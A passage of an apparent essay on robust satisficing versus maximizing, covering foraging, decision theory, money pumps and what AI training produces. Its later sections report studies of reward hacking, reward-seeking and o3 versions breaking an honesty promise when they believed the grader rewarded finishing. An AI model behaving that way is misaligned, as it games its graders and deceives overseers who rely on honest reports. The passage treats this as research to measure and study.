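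Later studies of rats and people favor a broad explanation of this kind. *Sex differences in patch-leaving foraging decisions in rats* suggests that the rats were optimizing more than food, because a foraging animal also has to consider predators, companions, the energy it uses, and what it might learn about its surroundings. In *Dopamine Modulates Dynamic Decision-Making during Foraging*, all 39 human participants overstayed, by 8 seconds on average. Predators can't fully explain this behavior in a laboratory. Nobody there was going to starve, so a survival threshold explains it no better, unless people bring habits from riskier settings into the laboratory.

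The shape of the food curve is another reason to stay late. In the example above, staying 50 percent too long lowers the intake rate by 5 percent, while leaving 50 percent too early lowers it by 13 percent. An animal that can't time its departures precisely should therefore aim to leave late. If its departure times have a standard deviation of 5 minutes, the average stay that maximizes its intake rises from 11.5 to 13.3 minutes. *Stochastic choice drives variability in patch foraging decisions in humans and rats* finds that humans and rats leave at widely differing times, in a way that fits random choice. Imprecise timing can't explain very long stays, but it makes modest overstaying weak evidence against maximizing.

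Foragers may also be uncertain about the habitat. Harhen and Bornstein (2023), in *Overharvesting in human patch foraging reflects rational structure learning and adaptive planning*, had people dig for virtual gems on planets whose mines ran out at different speeds. Players could keep digging or spend time traveling to a fresh planet. In the model, a player infers from experience what kinds of planet exist and gives less weight to future rewards when that inference is uncertain. An uncertain player therefore stays longer on the current planet, because gems from the next one come only after a trip.

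The player in this model responds to uncertainty by preferring what it already has, much as the robust satisficer does, but without a threshold. *Uncertainty drives deviations in normative foraging decision strategies* (Kilpatrick, Davidson and El Hady, 2021) reports a related result for foragers that update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Such a forager may stay too long in poor patches and leave rich ones too early, because it needs time to learn which kind it is in. Some of the studies that fitted neither of Carmel and Ben-Haim's models showed this pattern. The forager also leaves when its estimate of the patch drops below a set level, so an observer could easily mistake it for a satisficer.

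If uncertainty about the habitat causes overstaying, the error should shrink with experience, as it did in the wasps. In *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*, it grew. The best stay was 89 seconds when travel was short and 147 seconds when it was long. The rats' first visits were close to the best length or shorter, but later visits grew to nearly double it in some conditions. A robust satisficer would behave like this as it filled up, because it would need less and less, but so would a maximizer that valued each extra bite less or a rat that was getting tired.

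Overstaying isn't universal. *Differential patch-leaving behavior during probabilistic foraging in humans and gerbils* reports that only the humans overharvested. Overstaying therefore probably has several causes, and robust satisficing could be one of them. But no study in the survey singled it out, and nearly all the rival explanations have more direct support.

### From organisms to artificial agents

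Even if every species hedged as the Sonoran annuals do, it would be risky to infer that capable artificial agents will do the same. Selection acts on lineages, and *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations* (Haaland, Wright and Ratikainen, 2019) describes conservative bet-hedging as a strategy of the genotype. But an individual animal can benefit from gambling for food if a large meal improves its fitness more than proportionally, so it may seek risk in one part of its life and hedge in another.

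A single agent with its own goals has no such lineage to protect. An AI system that runs as thousands of copies is more like a lineage, because a mistake the copies share would affect all of them at once. Whoever receives their combined results might therefore want the copies to behave differently from one another, but each copy would do so only if its training or instructions took the combined results into account.

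Organisms also hedge partly because they have few alternatives. A seed can't consult a forecast or move to a wetter valley. A capable agent often has options like these, so it has less need to hedge.

An evolved hedge can also become outdated. Ortiz-Ross (2025), in *Weather the storm by spreading your investments*, discusses work by Cuello and colleagues on how changing rainfall alters the best germination strategy for Sonoran annuals. Plants can adjust an inherited strategy only through generations of selection, but a learning agent can revise its hedge as soon as it notices the change.

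The organisms we can observe are also a biased sample. Every living species has avoided extinction so far, and biologists tend to look for hedging in species that already seem to hedge. To know how much hedging helps, we would need to count the hedging lineages that died out and the unhedged ones that did well. Beaumont and colleagues' experiment avoids this problem because they followed all 12 lines from the start. Ten of those lines kept up by producing new mutants, without evolving a hedge. The researchers made this easier by extending each round until a mutant appeared, but the result suggests that an agent able to invent new responses quickly enough may not need to prepare them in advance.

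An observer who recorded only calories would have seen the ant colonies pass up richer food and might have concluded that they had enough, even though their growth was about as good as it could be. Similarly, an artificial agent that stops acquiring money may have reached its threshold, or it may be maximizing something that more money doesn't currently help. The maximizing agent would start acquiring money again as soon as it found a use for more.

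## Whether exploitation or reflection would turn a satisficer into a maximizer

Rivals might exploit a satisficing agent until it learns to maximize, or the agent might examine its own rule and replace it with one it thinks is better. If either is likely, capable agents won't stay satisficers for long, however well satisficing suits an unpredictable world.

### The argument from sure losses

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued in 2007 that the threat of exploitation would push AI systems toward maximizing, and Eliezer Yudkowsky later developed the argument. The philosopher Adam Bales sets out its premises in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), roughly as follows.

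1. If an agent's preferences break the axioms of expected utility, someone can offer it a series of trades that it will accept and that is certain to leave it worse off.
2. Capable AI systems won't accept such trades.
3. So capable AI systems will obey the axioms and act as if they were maximizing expected utility.

The first of the four axioms, completeness, requires the agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Transitivity requires an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, to like A at least as much as C. Independence requires an agent that prefers A to B to keep that preference when each is mixed with the same chance of some third option. Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is better than B and another is worse.

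The clearest case is a violation of transitivity. Suppose an agent prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana, and an apple to a carrot, and will pay a penny for each improvement. If it starts with an apple, then after three trades it has its apple back and is three pence poorer. If it starts with £3 and keeps trading, it runs out of money after a hundred rounds of these three trades. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump.

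A satisficer is open to a milder form of exploitation. If it holds an option worth 70 and accepts anything worth at least 50, it might swap for one worth 65, then one worth 60, and so on. But it will refuse to go below 50, so an exploiter can take at most 20. Simon's firm, which chooses the best of the options in front of it, would refuse even the first swap.

### Preferences with gaps

Completeness is harder to defend. In *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley points out that most of the theorems people cite in these arguments give conditions for representing preferences with expected utility and don't involve sure losses. Wald's complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

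Thornley's example of an incomplete preference is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone who prefers neither might be indifferent, in which case adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. If she still has no preference, she has a preferential gap. Deep uncertainty can produce gaps too. An agent that puts the chance of state 1 in the payoff table somewhere between 0.5 and 0.7 may have no preference between policies A and B, since A is better at one end of the range and B at the other. Adding one unit to B wouldn't create a preference.

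An agent with gaps in its preferences can lose money. It might swap the egg and a dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, and so lose a dollar. Its preferences permit both swaps but don't require either, whereas the fruit trader's preferences require every trade. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, it then won't accept the egg alone.

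He shows that this policy never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades and its own later choices. In an unpredictable world, the agent often can't foresee the trades. Thornley answers that any loss then results from ignorance rather than from gaps in the agent's preferences. This seems right, because an expected utility maximizer can also sell something today and regret it when an unexpected offer arrives tomorrow.

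A better objection is that the policy makes an agent's choices depend on its history. The more options the agent has turned down, the more later choices the policy rules out, and after many trades it might behave much like an agent with complete preferences. Sami Petersen argued that this needn't happen. Bales suspects that the exploitation argument for completeness succeeds if the aim is only to predict behavior. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues agree with Thornley and Petersen and suggest building tool-like systems with locally coherent preferences that no single utility function represents.

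Developers may remove the gaps in a model's preferences for reasons unrelated to exploitation. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that the people whose judgments train AI systems generally have to pick one of two answers and can't call them incomparable, so a fully rational person can appear to make mistakes. The same difficulty affects attempts to measure a model's preferences. *Utility Engineering* (2025), which computes utilities from language models' choices, calls preferences coherent if they are complete and transitive. But a choice between two options isn't enough to distinguish a gap from indifference. The tester also has to improve one option slightly and see whether the choice changes.

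### When a cautious agent learns something

An agent with complete preferences can still get into trouble if it guards against the worst case. The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein raise this objection in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009), and an earlier version, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), gives a numerical example with an urn like Ellsberg's.

Suppose an agent bets on a ball drawn from Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. A win pays 90. The agent follows Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, so it values each bet at its lowest expected payoff over all the possible mixes. If the ball is yellow, the agent wins. Otherwise, the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow and must then bet on red or black.

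| Plan if the ball isn't yellow | Value before the draw | Value after learning that it isn't yellow |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on black | 60 | 0 |
| Bet on red | 30 | 30 |

Before the draw, a plan to bet on black wins with 60 of the 90 balls whatever the mix, while a plan to bet on red might win with only 30, if there are no yellow balls. So the agent plans to bet on black. After it learns that the ball isn't yellow, it switches to red, because there may be no black balls, whereas red still has at least a one-third chance.

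An exploiter can profit from this. Suppose the agent is offered a free ticket that pays if the ball is red or yellow. It would pay up to 30 to keep its choice open instead, because it expects to bet on black. It then switches to red or yellow, and ends up with the same ticket it could have had for free, minus the fee. Whatever the color of the ball, it would have been better off taking the free ticket.

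The info-gap rule can lead to the same reversal. Suppose the agent estimates that there are 30 black and 30 yellow balls, and wants at least a 40 percent chance of winning. Before the draw, the plan to bet on black meets that standard for every mix, while the plan to bet on red fails if the estimate is off by more than 24 balls. After the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow, the bet on black meets the standard for errors of up to only 10 balls, and the bet on red for errors of up to 15. A robust satisficer that keeps the same standard therefore switches from black to red.

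### Planning ahead, sticking to the plan, or changing the beliefs

An agent that knows it will switch can plan around the switch. If it doesn't learn whether the ball is yellow, it can bet on black as it wanted to, so it would pay up to 30 to avoid finding out. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think this ought to embarrass the agent. A smoker who throws away her cigarettes is protecting herself against a craving she can't reason away, but the agent created its own model of the urn and could change it. Paying not to know is also a sure loss, because the agent could have found out, bet on black anyway, and kept the fee.

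That suggests sticking to the plan. Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff proposed a way to do this. When the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow, it discards whichever distributions would make it switch, which here means every mix with 15 or fewer black balls. It then bets on black and has lost nothing.

The objection is that nothing the agent learned about the urn justifies ignoring those mixes. If yellow had paid nothing, the agent would have planned to bet on red and wouldn't have discarded any of them. Suppose it has to buy the yellow part of the bet separately. At a price of 29 it buys and later bets on black, but at 31 it doesn't buy and later bets on red. When it chooses between red and black, it has the same information in both cases, and the payoffs differ only by money it has already spent. Al-Najjar and Weinstein compare this to the sunk-cost fallacy.

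They may be right that reflection would make the agent uncomfortable, but the coherence argument requires a sure loss, and an agent that sticks to its plan doesn't suffer one. Sticking to a plan is difficult in practice, though, because the agent must work out the whole plan in advance. A Bayesian can wait and calculate only for what actually happens, which Al-Najjar and Weinstein note may be exponentially easier. An agent in an unpredictable world will also meet events that its plan never covered, so the plan is least useful in the situations where the agent has most reason to be cautious.

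In 2003, Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider worked out which sets of beliefs never lead to a reversal. The set must be rectangular, a condition that also makes robust Markov decision processes easier to solve. This means that if two distributions are in the set, so is any distribution that combines the first one's chance of learning something with the second one's beliefs after learning it. The set of beliefs about the urn isn't rectangular. If there are no black balls, the chance that the ball isn't yellow is one third. If there are no yellow balls, the chance of red once yellow is excluded is also one third. Combining these gives a one-ninth chance of red, which would mean 10 red balls, but the agent knows there are 30.

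The agent can enlarge its set until it passes, but it then has to allow for an urn in which all 90 balls are red. It therefore values the bet on black or yellow at zero, and avoids reversals only by ignoring the one thing it knew for certain, that 60 of the balls would win. The alternative is to apply the theory only where no reversals occur, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that the excluded cases are not unusual. Galeazzi and Rich (2025) note in *The evolution of ambiguous beliefs* that later work has softened the criticism by finding further conditions that prevent reversals and by disputing some of the examples.

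### How strong the pressure is

An agent that is open to exploitation may never meet anyone able and willing to exploit it. Bales points out that an exploiter needs to know the agent's preferences, want to profit from them, and have the right goods to trade. Such an exploiter usually has easier methods, which work even on agents with perfectly consistent preferences. Fraudsters lie, for example, and skilled investors profit from knowing more than the people they trade with.

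Some successful organizations have inconsistent preferences. If Alice ranks three plans X, Y, Z, Bob ranks them Y, Z, X, and Carol ranks them Z, X, Y, then a board that decides by majority vote prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Companies in highly competitive markets still decide by majority vote, presumably because the danger of exploitation is small or because voting has other benefits. Bales also mentions evidence that many animals obey the axioms more closely than humans do, so greater intelligence doesn't guarantee greater consistency.

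Consistency also has drawbacks. Working out the best choice across a detailed model of the world is computationally intractable, and developers could put the same effort into improving the system at something else. An inconsistent agent also may not want a consistent successor. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a successor with transitive preferences must lack at least one of these preferences. A successor that preferred A to C would use resources to replace C with A, which the original agent considers worse.

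The first premise is also not fully supported, because nobody has found a money pump for agents that violate the continuity axiom. Such an agent might pay a penny to avoid a 10 percent risk of some disaster, and also pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk of it. That may be poor judgment, but it isn't a sure loss, because the agent gets the reduction in risk it paid for.

Bales concludes that exploitation will probably push AI systems to behave more like expected utility maximizers, mainly in common situations and where exploitation is a serious danger. This is much weaker than the original conclusion. A system could be consistent when it trades and still satisfice when it plans a research program.

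The pressure also depends on what the training process rewards. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) considers systems that have absolute prohibitions but may take very small risks of breaking them. Suppose such a system may run a 1 percent risk of killing someone, and it is pointing a revolver at a bystander, with one of the 100 chambers loaded. If the loaded chamber is next to fire, many other people will die unless the system pulls the trigger. The system wouldn't pull the trigger if it knew the next chamber was loaded, because of the prohibition, or if it knew the chamber was empty, because it would have no reason to. But it does pull the trigger when it doesn't know, which violates Savage's axioms.

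Barrington argues that training needn't remove this pattern. If developers punish a medical system for prescribing a painkiller that has a 50 percent chance of killing the patient, even when the patient recovers, the system gains nothing by ignoring the prohibition. That is correct, but it shows only that developers could preserve a limit on risk by rewarding it. A training process that scored only results would not preserve the limit.

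Even if the full conclusion were true, we could predict very little from it alone. The fruit trader could be maximizing a utility function that ranks a banana highest at noon, a carrot at one o'clock and an apple at two. As with tallying, some function fits whatever the agent does, so Bales thinks we also need to know what kind of utility function AI systems are likely to have. For the same reason, a satisficer may already count as maximizing something, and if it does, the argument gives it no reason to change.

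### When a satisficer can rewrite itself

An agent might give up satisficing without any pressure from outside. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that one easy way for a self-improving satisficer to reach its target is to turn itself into a maximizer. If U is the utility it cares about, then in general

E[U | the agent maximizes U] ≥ E[U | the agent satisfices U].

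A maximizer always chooses the option with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes chooses a different one. Armstrong allows an exception when other agents penalize maximizers.

A commenter on his post gave an example in which the satisficer has to change. Sally wants an expected 9 paperclips and is about to appear on a game show. The host tosses a coin. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses, she gets 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so she expects 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximizer she would refuse the 9 and expect 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 10 = 9. So she rewrites herself as a maximizer before the show. She could instead choose her whole strategy in advance and commit to refusing the 9, but then she would already be behaving like a maximizer.

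With a target of 8.5, Sally could stay as she is. Becoming a maximizer would also meet the target, so her rule would permit the change but not favor it. Her decision would depend on how she chose between acceptable options, for example by taking the first she thought of or the one that needed the least work. Armstrong worries that rewriting oneself may take less work than carrying out a complicated plan.

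A satisficer may become a maximizer, and it would then have no reason to change back if that would lower its expected utility. If a satisficer has a 1 percent chance of becoming a maximizer each time it rewrites itself, the chance that it is still a satisficer is about 37 percent after 100 rewrites and under 1 percent after 500. A satisficer that breaks ties in favor of leaving itself unchanged wouldn't drift like this.

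Armstrong's argument applies to agents that would like more but settle for enough. If Sally put no value on paperclips beyond the ninth, she would gain nothing by holding out for a tenth. Armstrong agrees, but says such an agent is already a maximizer whose utility function has a ceiling.

He later looked for designs that resist the change. In *Agents that don’t become maximisers* (2017), the agent tries to keep its expected utility inside a range. Suppose three actions yield 0, 5 and 10, one of them, chosen at random, will become unavailable, and the agent aims for an expected utility between 4 and 6. A maximizer would average about 8.3, which is too high. The agent can average 5 by choosing 0 over 5, 5 over 10, and 10 over 0. These preferences are cyclic, and no consistent ranking of the actions gives an average inside the range.

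This agent has a reason not to become a maximizer, but it has other faults. Armstrong describes the design as highly unstable because the agent will often rewrite itself into something else. It may avoid evidence that could move its expectations out of the range. It could also defeat its designer's aim of moderation by following an extreme plan worth 10 half the time and doing nothing the other half.

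### Whether rewriting is too risky

Armstrong's inequality assumes that the maximizer actually maximizes U. An agent with a faulty model can only build a maximizer of its estimates of U. In the earlier search example with faulty estimates, the maximizer that examined 10,000 options got nothing on average, while the satisficer got 2.27. The satisficer would still have calculated that becoming a maximizer was an improvement, because it didn't know about the fault.

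Suppose also that Sally's rewrite has a chance p of failing and leaving her with no paperclips. Rewriting then gives her 9(1 − p) expected paperclips, while staying as she is still gives her 8.5. If she needs only 8, staying is enough whatever p is, while rewriting is enough only if p is below about 11 percent, so a robust satisficer would stay. An agent that wanted the highest expected number of paperclips would rewrite itself whenever it thought p was below about 5.6 percent.

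But if Sally needs 8.8, staying can't meet her target, and rewriting can as long as p is no more than about 2.2 percent, so a robust satisficer would take the risk. Unpredictability therefore gives a robust agent a reason not to rewrite itself only if its target is modest enough for its present rule to meet. The agent may also come to see keeping that rule as more dangerous than rewriting it, for instance if it finds that its threshold no longer fits its circumstances.

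### What selection favors

Competition for survival may produce maximizers even without exploitation or reflection. *The Evolution of Bayesian Updating* (2013), by the philosopher Samir Okasha, gives a model in which competition favors Bayesian maximizers. In the model, an animal can stay put, climb a tree or flee, and the number of offspring it can expect from each choice depends on which predator is nearby.

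| | No predator (probability 1/2) | Snake (1/3) | Leopard (1/6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Climb | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Flee | 6 | 1 | 2 |

A signal reveals whether a predator is present but not which kind. An animal that ignores the signal and always stays put averages 5 offspring. One that follows maximin averages 5.67. It stays put when the signal indicates safety and flees when it indicates danger, because fleeing guarantees at least 1 offspring. A Bayesian climbs when the signal indicates danger, because snakes are twice as common as leopards, and averages 6.33. Okasha proves that no other way of responding to signals does better on average, since the Bayesian makes the best choice for each signal.

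A satisficer that needs an average of only one offspring, and picks at random among the actions that provide this, averages 4.5, fewer than the animal that ignores the signal. Selection depends on how many offspring an animal has relative to its rivals, so having enough doesn't help if others have more.

Okasha's result requires the animal to behave as if it knew the true probabilities. He thinks past selection could produce this behavior in a stable environment. The result also requires each individual's risk to be independent of the others'. When the whole population shares a risk, as with Cohen's droughts, selection can favor other behavior. An animal can behave like a Bayesian without calculating anything, by following the rule "climb at the warning."

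Galeazzi and Rich dropped the assumption of known probabilities and got mixed results. They placed 200 simulated agents on a grid of 400 randomly generated decision problems, each with a set of possible probability distributions. Maxmin agents and regret minimizers used the whole set, while each expected utility maximizer used one distribution picked at random from it. After every 50 rounds, the worst-performing tenth of the agents died, and new agents replaced them that were more likely to be of the more successful types.

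When agents faced problems alone, maximizers usually took over if there were five or seven possible actions, but a type of regret minimizer usually took over if there were three. When the agents played coordination games, which reward both players for choosing the same action, either maxmin agents or regret minimizers always took over.

Part of the reason is that cautious agents with the same vague beliefs make the same choice, while maximizers with different precise beliefs fail to coordinate. Galeazzi and Rich therefore gave all the maximizers in each game the same probability distribution, but the maximizers still rarely survived. They often coordinated on a worse outcome, like two people who would both rather meet at the bar but who each wait in the bathroom because they expect to find the other there.

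These maximizers were handicapped because they picked a distribution at random, which a sensible maximizer wouldn't do. A maximizer that used the average of the set, or learned from earlier games what the others tend to do, might have done much better. The simulations are still good evidence that caution can help when the uncertainty comes from other agents, whose choices aren't random draws. But every type of agent except the random one was maximizing or minimizing something, and none had a threshold.

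## What training across varied environments produces in AI systems

In Galeazzi and Rich's simulations, cautious agents sometimes took over because the least successful agents died. Training instead adjusts a single AI system to make high-scoring behavior more likely, and a terrible result lowers the score without ending the run. Developers now train on many kinds of task at once, which seems like it should produce robust policies.

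### What an average score rewards

Suppose the three states in the payoff table are training environments, which a system encounters 70, 20 and 10 percent of the time. If it can't tell them apart, training favors policy A, which averages 69. If developers make the environments equally common, the averages become about 23 for A, 50 for B and 40 for C, so training favors B. Training maximized the average in both cases and only the mix of environments changed, although the switch to B could look as if the system had learned to hedge.

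A system that can tell the environments apart can use A in state 1, B in state 2 and C in state 3. This averages 86 on the original mix and about 67 on the equal mix, more than any single policy. Varied training therefore rewards recognizing the situation and adapting to it, much as reliable cues favor plasticity in plants.

An agent can also do terribly in rare environments despite a high average. Developers who care about those environments can change what the system trains on. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes a method for two-player games that stores a collection of opponents and, for each one, environments where the learner's regret is high. It then keeps training the learner on the opponent-environment pairs with the highest regret. An agent that followed policy A would keep meeting state 3, where its regret is 90, until it changed its policy. This pushes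 the agent toward minimax regret, which doesn't use a satisficing threshold.

Samvelyan also looked for weaknesses in TiZero, a strong agent that plays a football video game. Samvelyan divided the pitch into 160 zones and searched each for starting positions where TiZero did much worse than a reference policy. The search found a variety of them, including some that involved the offside rule, which showed that TiZero was not robust even though it won most matches.

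Some training rewards have a threshold. A coding system may get a reward of 1 if its program passes a set of tests and 0 if it doesn't, so it earns nothing extra for writing a better program than the tests require. GRPO, a common training method, compares several attempts at the same task, and if they all pass, that task creates no pressure to change. The system may learn to stop at "good enough" on each task. Across tasks, however, training keeps increasing the share it passes, so the result resembles a maximizer whose utility on each task is 1 for passing and 0 for failing.

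### Low regret requires a model

Two theorems by researchers at Google DeepMind complicate a contrast that advocates of robust satisficing often draw between it and prediction. These advocates say that an agent that can't model its world should choose a plan that doesn't depend on an accurate model.

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that makes a single decision after someone changes its environment, for example by fixing the value of a variable or adding noise to it. The agent knows what changed but can't retrain. They prove that if the agent has low regret after every change in a large class, an observer could reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment from the agent's choices alone. The model includes which variables affect which others and how strongly.

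A simple case shows how choices can reveal a model. Suppose an agent wins 1 for correctly guessing whether a light is on, and the light is normally on 30 percent of the time. An experimenter now forces it on with probability q and otherwise leaves it alone, so the chance that it is on becomes

q + (1 − q) × 0.3.

An optimal agent switches its guess from "off" to "on" when the probability of "on" reaches one half, at a q of about 0.286. An observer who sees where the agent switches can solve the equation for the 30 percent, so the agent's policy must contain that information. An agent with an average regret of up to 0.02 per guess might switch slightly early or late, and the observer's estimate could then be off by about 0.014.

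Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had some treatment. To make good decisions immediately, the doctor needs to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

The theorem requires the agent to cope with changes to every variable that affects its results. It also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't influence the environment, which excludes most planning problems, though Richens and Everitt expect they could relax this assumption. The theorem doesn't cover changes that introduce entirely new variables, so it doesn't apply to unawareness.

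Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a similar result for agents that act over many steps. The agent receives goals made up of as many as n subgoals in sequence, and some goals let it choose between two such sequences. Its chance of achieving each goal must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. An observer can offer it a choice between two incompatible goals and infer from its first action which one is easier to achieve. Enough of these choices reveal the probability P of any move from one state to another, with an error of at most

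√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

| Subgoals | Success compared with the best possible | True probability | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90% | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| 50 | 90% | 0.01 | 0.02 |

So even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as it could must have a fairly accurate model, if it does so on very long goals. But in the last row, the possible error is twice the probability. An agent can therefore meet this standard of competence without distinguishing a 1 percent risk from no risk, even though robust plans are often meant to guard against rare disasters.

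The proof assumes a finite world that the agent can fully observe, where the probabilities never change and the agent can always return to any earlier state. It also applies only to agents with goals that take more than one step. Richens and colleagues show that an agent could choose perfectly among goals for the next step without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities.

The researchers tested the idea on agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals that it could have achieved, which violates the theorem's conditions. They could still recover the world's probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. An agent can therefore contain a good model and do well on average without being robust in the worst case.

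These theorems weaken the contrast between modeling the world and being robust to it, but they measure robustness by a maximizer's standard, regret, which compares the agent with the best policy for each environment or goal. An agent may not need a model to stay above a modest fixed threshold, even though it needs one to keep regret low everywhere. Policy C, for example, guarantees 40 in all three states, and an agent can follow it without knowing which state it is in or how likely each one is, though its regret in state 1 is 60.

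The theorems give reason to doubt that an agent could do nearly as well as possible in a world it can't model. Richens and colleagues conclude that where learning a model isn't feasible, nobody can guarantee that an agent will manage long tasks, and it will have to learn as it goes. Learning as it goes doesn't require satisficing, since Zhu and colleagues' agent keeps maximizing even when it enters a state it has never seen.

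### A strategy that works wherever there is a grader

Training on many tasks can also strengthen habits that nobody intended to reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. If z measures how strongly an attempt shows some trait, and w is the weight that training gives the attempt, then the average of z changes by

Cov(w, z) / (average of w).

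Suppose half of a system's attempts show the trait, and training gives these a weight of 1.1 and the others 0.9. The covariance is 0.05, so the share with the trait rises to 55 percent. In the paper's simplest experiment, the reward depended only on the quality of an action, not on the trait. The trait still spread when it tended to occur in high-quality actions and declined when it tended to occur in poor ones. If no action showed the trait at the start, it never appeared.

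Caution could spread in this way if cautious attempts happened to score well. A habit of working out what the grader wants, which is a kind of reward-seeking, could spread the same way. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. According to a hypothesis in the post *Physics of RL*, more varied training makes this kind of reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

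A rough calculation shows why varied training could favor general strategies. Suppose a system gets 1,000 training updates, and each multiplies the odds of any strategy that worked by 1.01. A general strategy that works everywhere gains from all 1,000 updates, so its odds rise about 21,000-fold. A trick that works in only one of ten environments gains from 100 updates, so its odds rise 2.7-fold. The general strategy can overtake the trick even if it starts out thousands of times rarer. With only two environments, it can overtake the trick only if it starts out less than about 145 times rarer.

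In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety in the training environments can make up for a very low initial probability of reward-seeking. A reader's comment on the post identifies the main condition, that reward-seeking must transfer between environments better than the system can learn each local skill. If practice at pleasing a code grader doesn't make a system more likely to think about graders in other environments, reward-seeking loses its advantage.

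Reward-seeking is easy to confuse with reward hacking, where a system earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) describes an agent in a boat-racing game that spins in circles to collect points. The agent is hacking the reward, but it isn't seeking reward because it has no concept of a grader. A coding model that decides not to cheat because a grader would probably notice is seeking reward without hacking it.

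A reward-seeker and a model that does what its developers want behave identically when the grader rewards what the developers want, so a test to distinguish them has to make the two differ. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other implied the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task that the models could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

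| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

Beliefs about the grader changed the later version's behavior by 78 percentage points and the earlier version's by 16. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend, on average, across 14 evaluations of coding style, such as whether to use double quotes. The versions differed much less when the documents set users against developers or other authorities rather than against the grader. This makes it unlikely that the later versions simply absorbed the documents better.

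The study is strong evidence that reward seeking became more common during this run. It is weaker evidence about the effect of task variety, because it compared stages of one run rather than runs with more and fewer kinds of task. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on the open model Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning and found no such increase.

The strategy "find out what scores well here, then do it" is robust in one sense, since it works on coding tasks, math problems and honesty tests. But it still maximizes reward and doesn't require a threshold for what counts as good enough. A system could therefore become more robust across its training environments while moving further from satisficing. The robustness is also limited because, as Højmark and colleagues point out, the strategy no longer determines what the system should do if there is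 no grader.

Reward-seekers may still be fairly easy to satisfy. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that many "fitness-seekers", a wider family of systems that want to do well under selection, could be satisfied at modest or even trivial cost. A typical reward-seeker, for example, cares only about the reward for its current actions. If that reward can't go above 1, the system has nothing more to gain once it is sure of getting 1. It behaves as a maximizer with a ceiling on its utility, like the agent with no use for a tenth paperclip.

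### Training toward a target

Developers can also build a threshold into training on purpose. *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing* (Li, Xu and Zhan, 2024) analyzes the fragility method for problems where the aim is to keep a loss low. It sets the target slightly above the lowest loss achievable on the data. If the lowest loss is 0.20 and the tolerance is 10 percent, the target is 0.22.

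Under fairly mild assumptions, the true expected loss provably ends up between 0.20 and 0.22 with enough data. If conditions then change, the loss can exceed this range by at most a fixed multiple of the size of the change. In experiments, the method beat ordinary training when data were scarce or conditions shifted, and it was less sensitive to its settings than worst-case optimization.

Ruan and colleagues have applied the same idea to Markov decision processes, and Li and colleagues report that it did better than the standard robust version in experiments.

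*Iterative Robust Satisficing*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, extends the approach to neural networks. The method aims for a set level of performance on the training data while minimizing fragility. This matters when a network relies on a misleading clue. Højmark and colleagues mention a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognize which hospital had taken an X-ray. Suppose 95 percent of patients come from hospitals where that clue works. A network that is right for 98 percent of them and 40 percent of everyone else has an overall accuracy of 95.1 percent. A network that is right for 96 percent and 80 percent has nearly the same overall accuracy, 95.2 percent, even though it is twice as accurate for the minority.

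In tests with rare image categories, misleading correlations and natural changes in tabular data, the new method consistently improved results for minority and worst-off groups without lowering overall accuracy. Each training step takes about as much computation as an ordinary one, which removes one practical objection to using robust satisficing on large models. However, the tests involved predicting labels, which is a much simpler problem than acting over many steps.

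In all these methods, the threshold is part of the training procedure. The resulting network doesn't necessarily have a threshold of its own, just as training that maximizes something doesn't necessarily produce a maximizer. The methods show that developers can select for robustness, but not that ordinary training produces it.

### Asking a language model for enough

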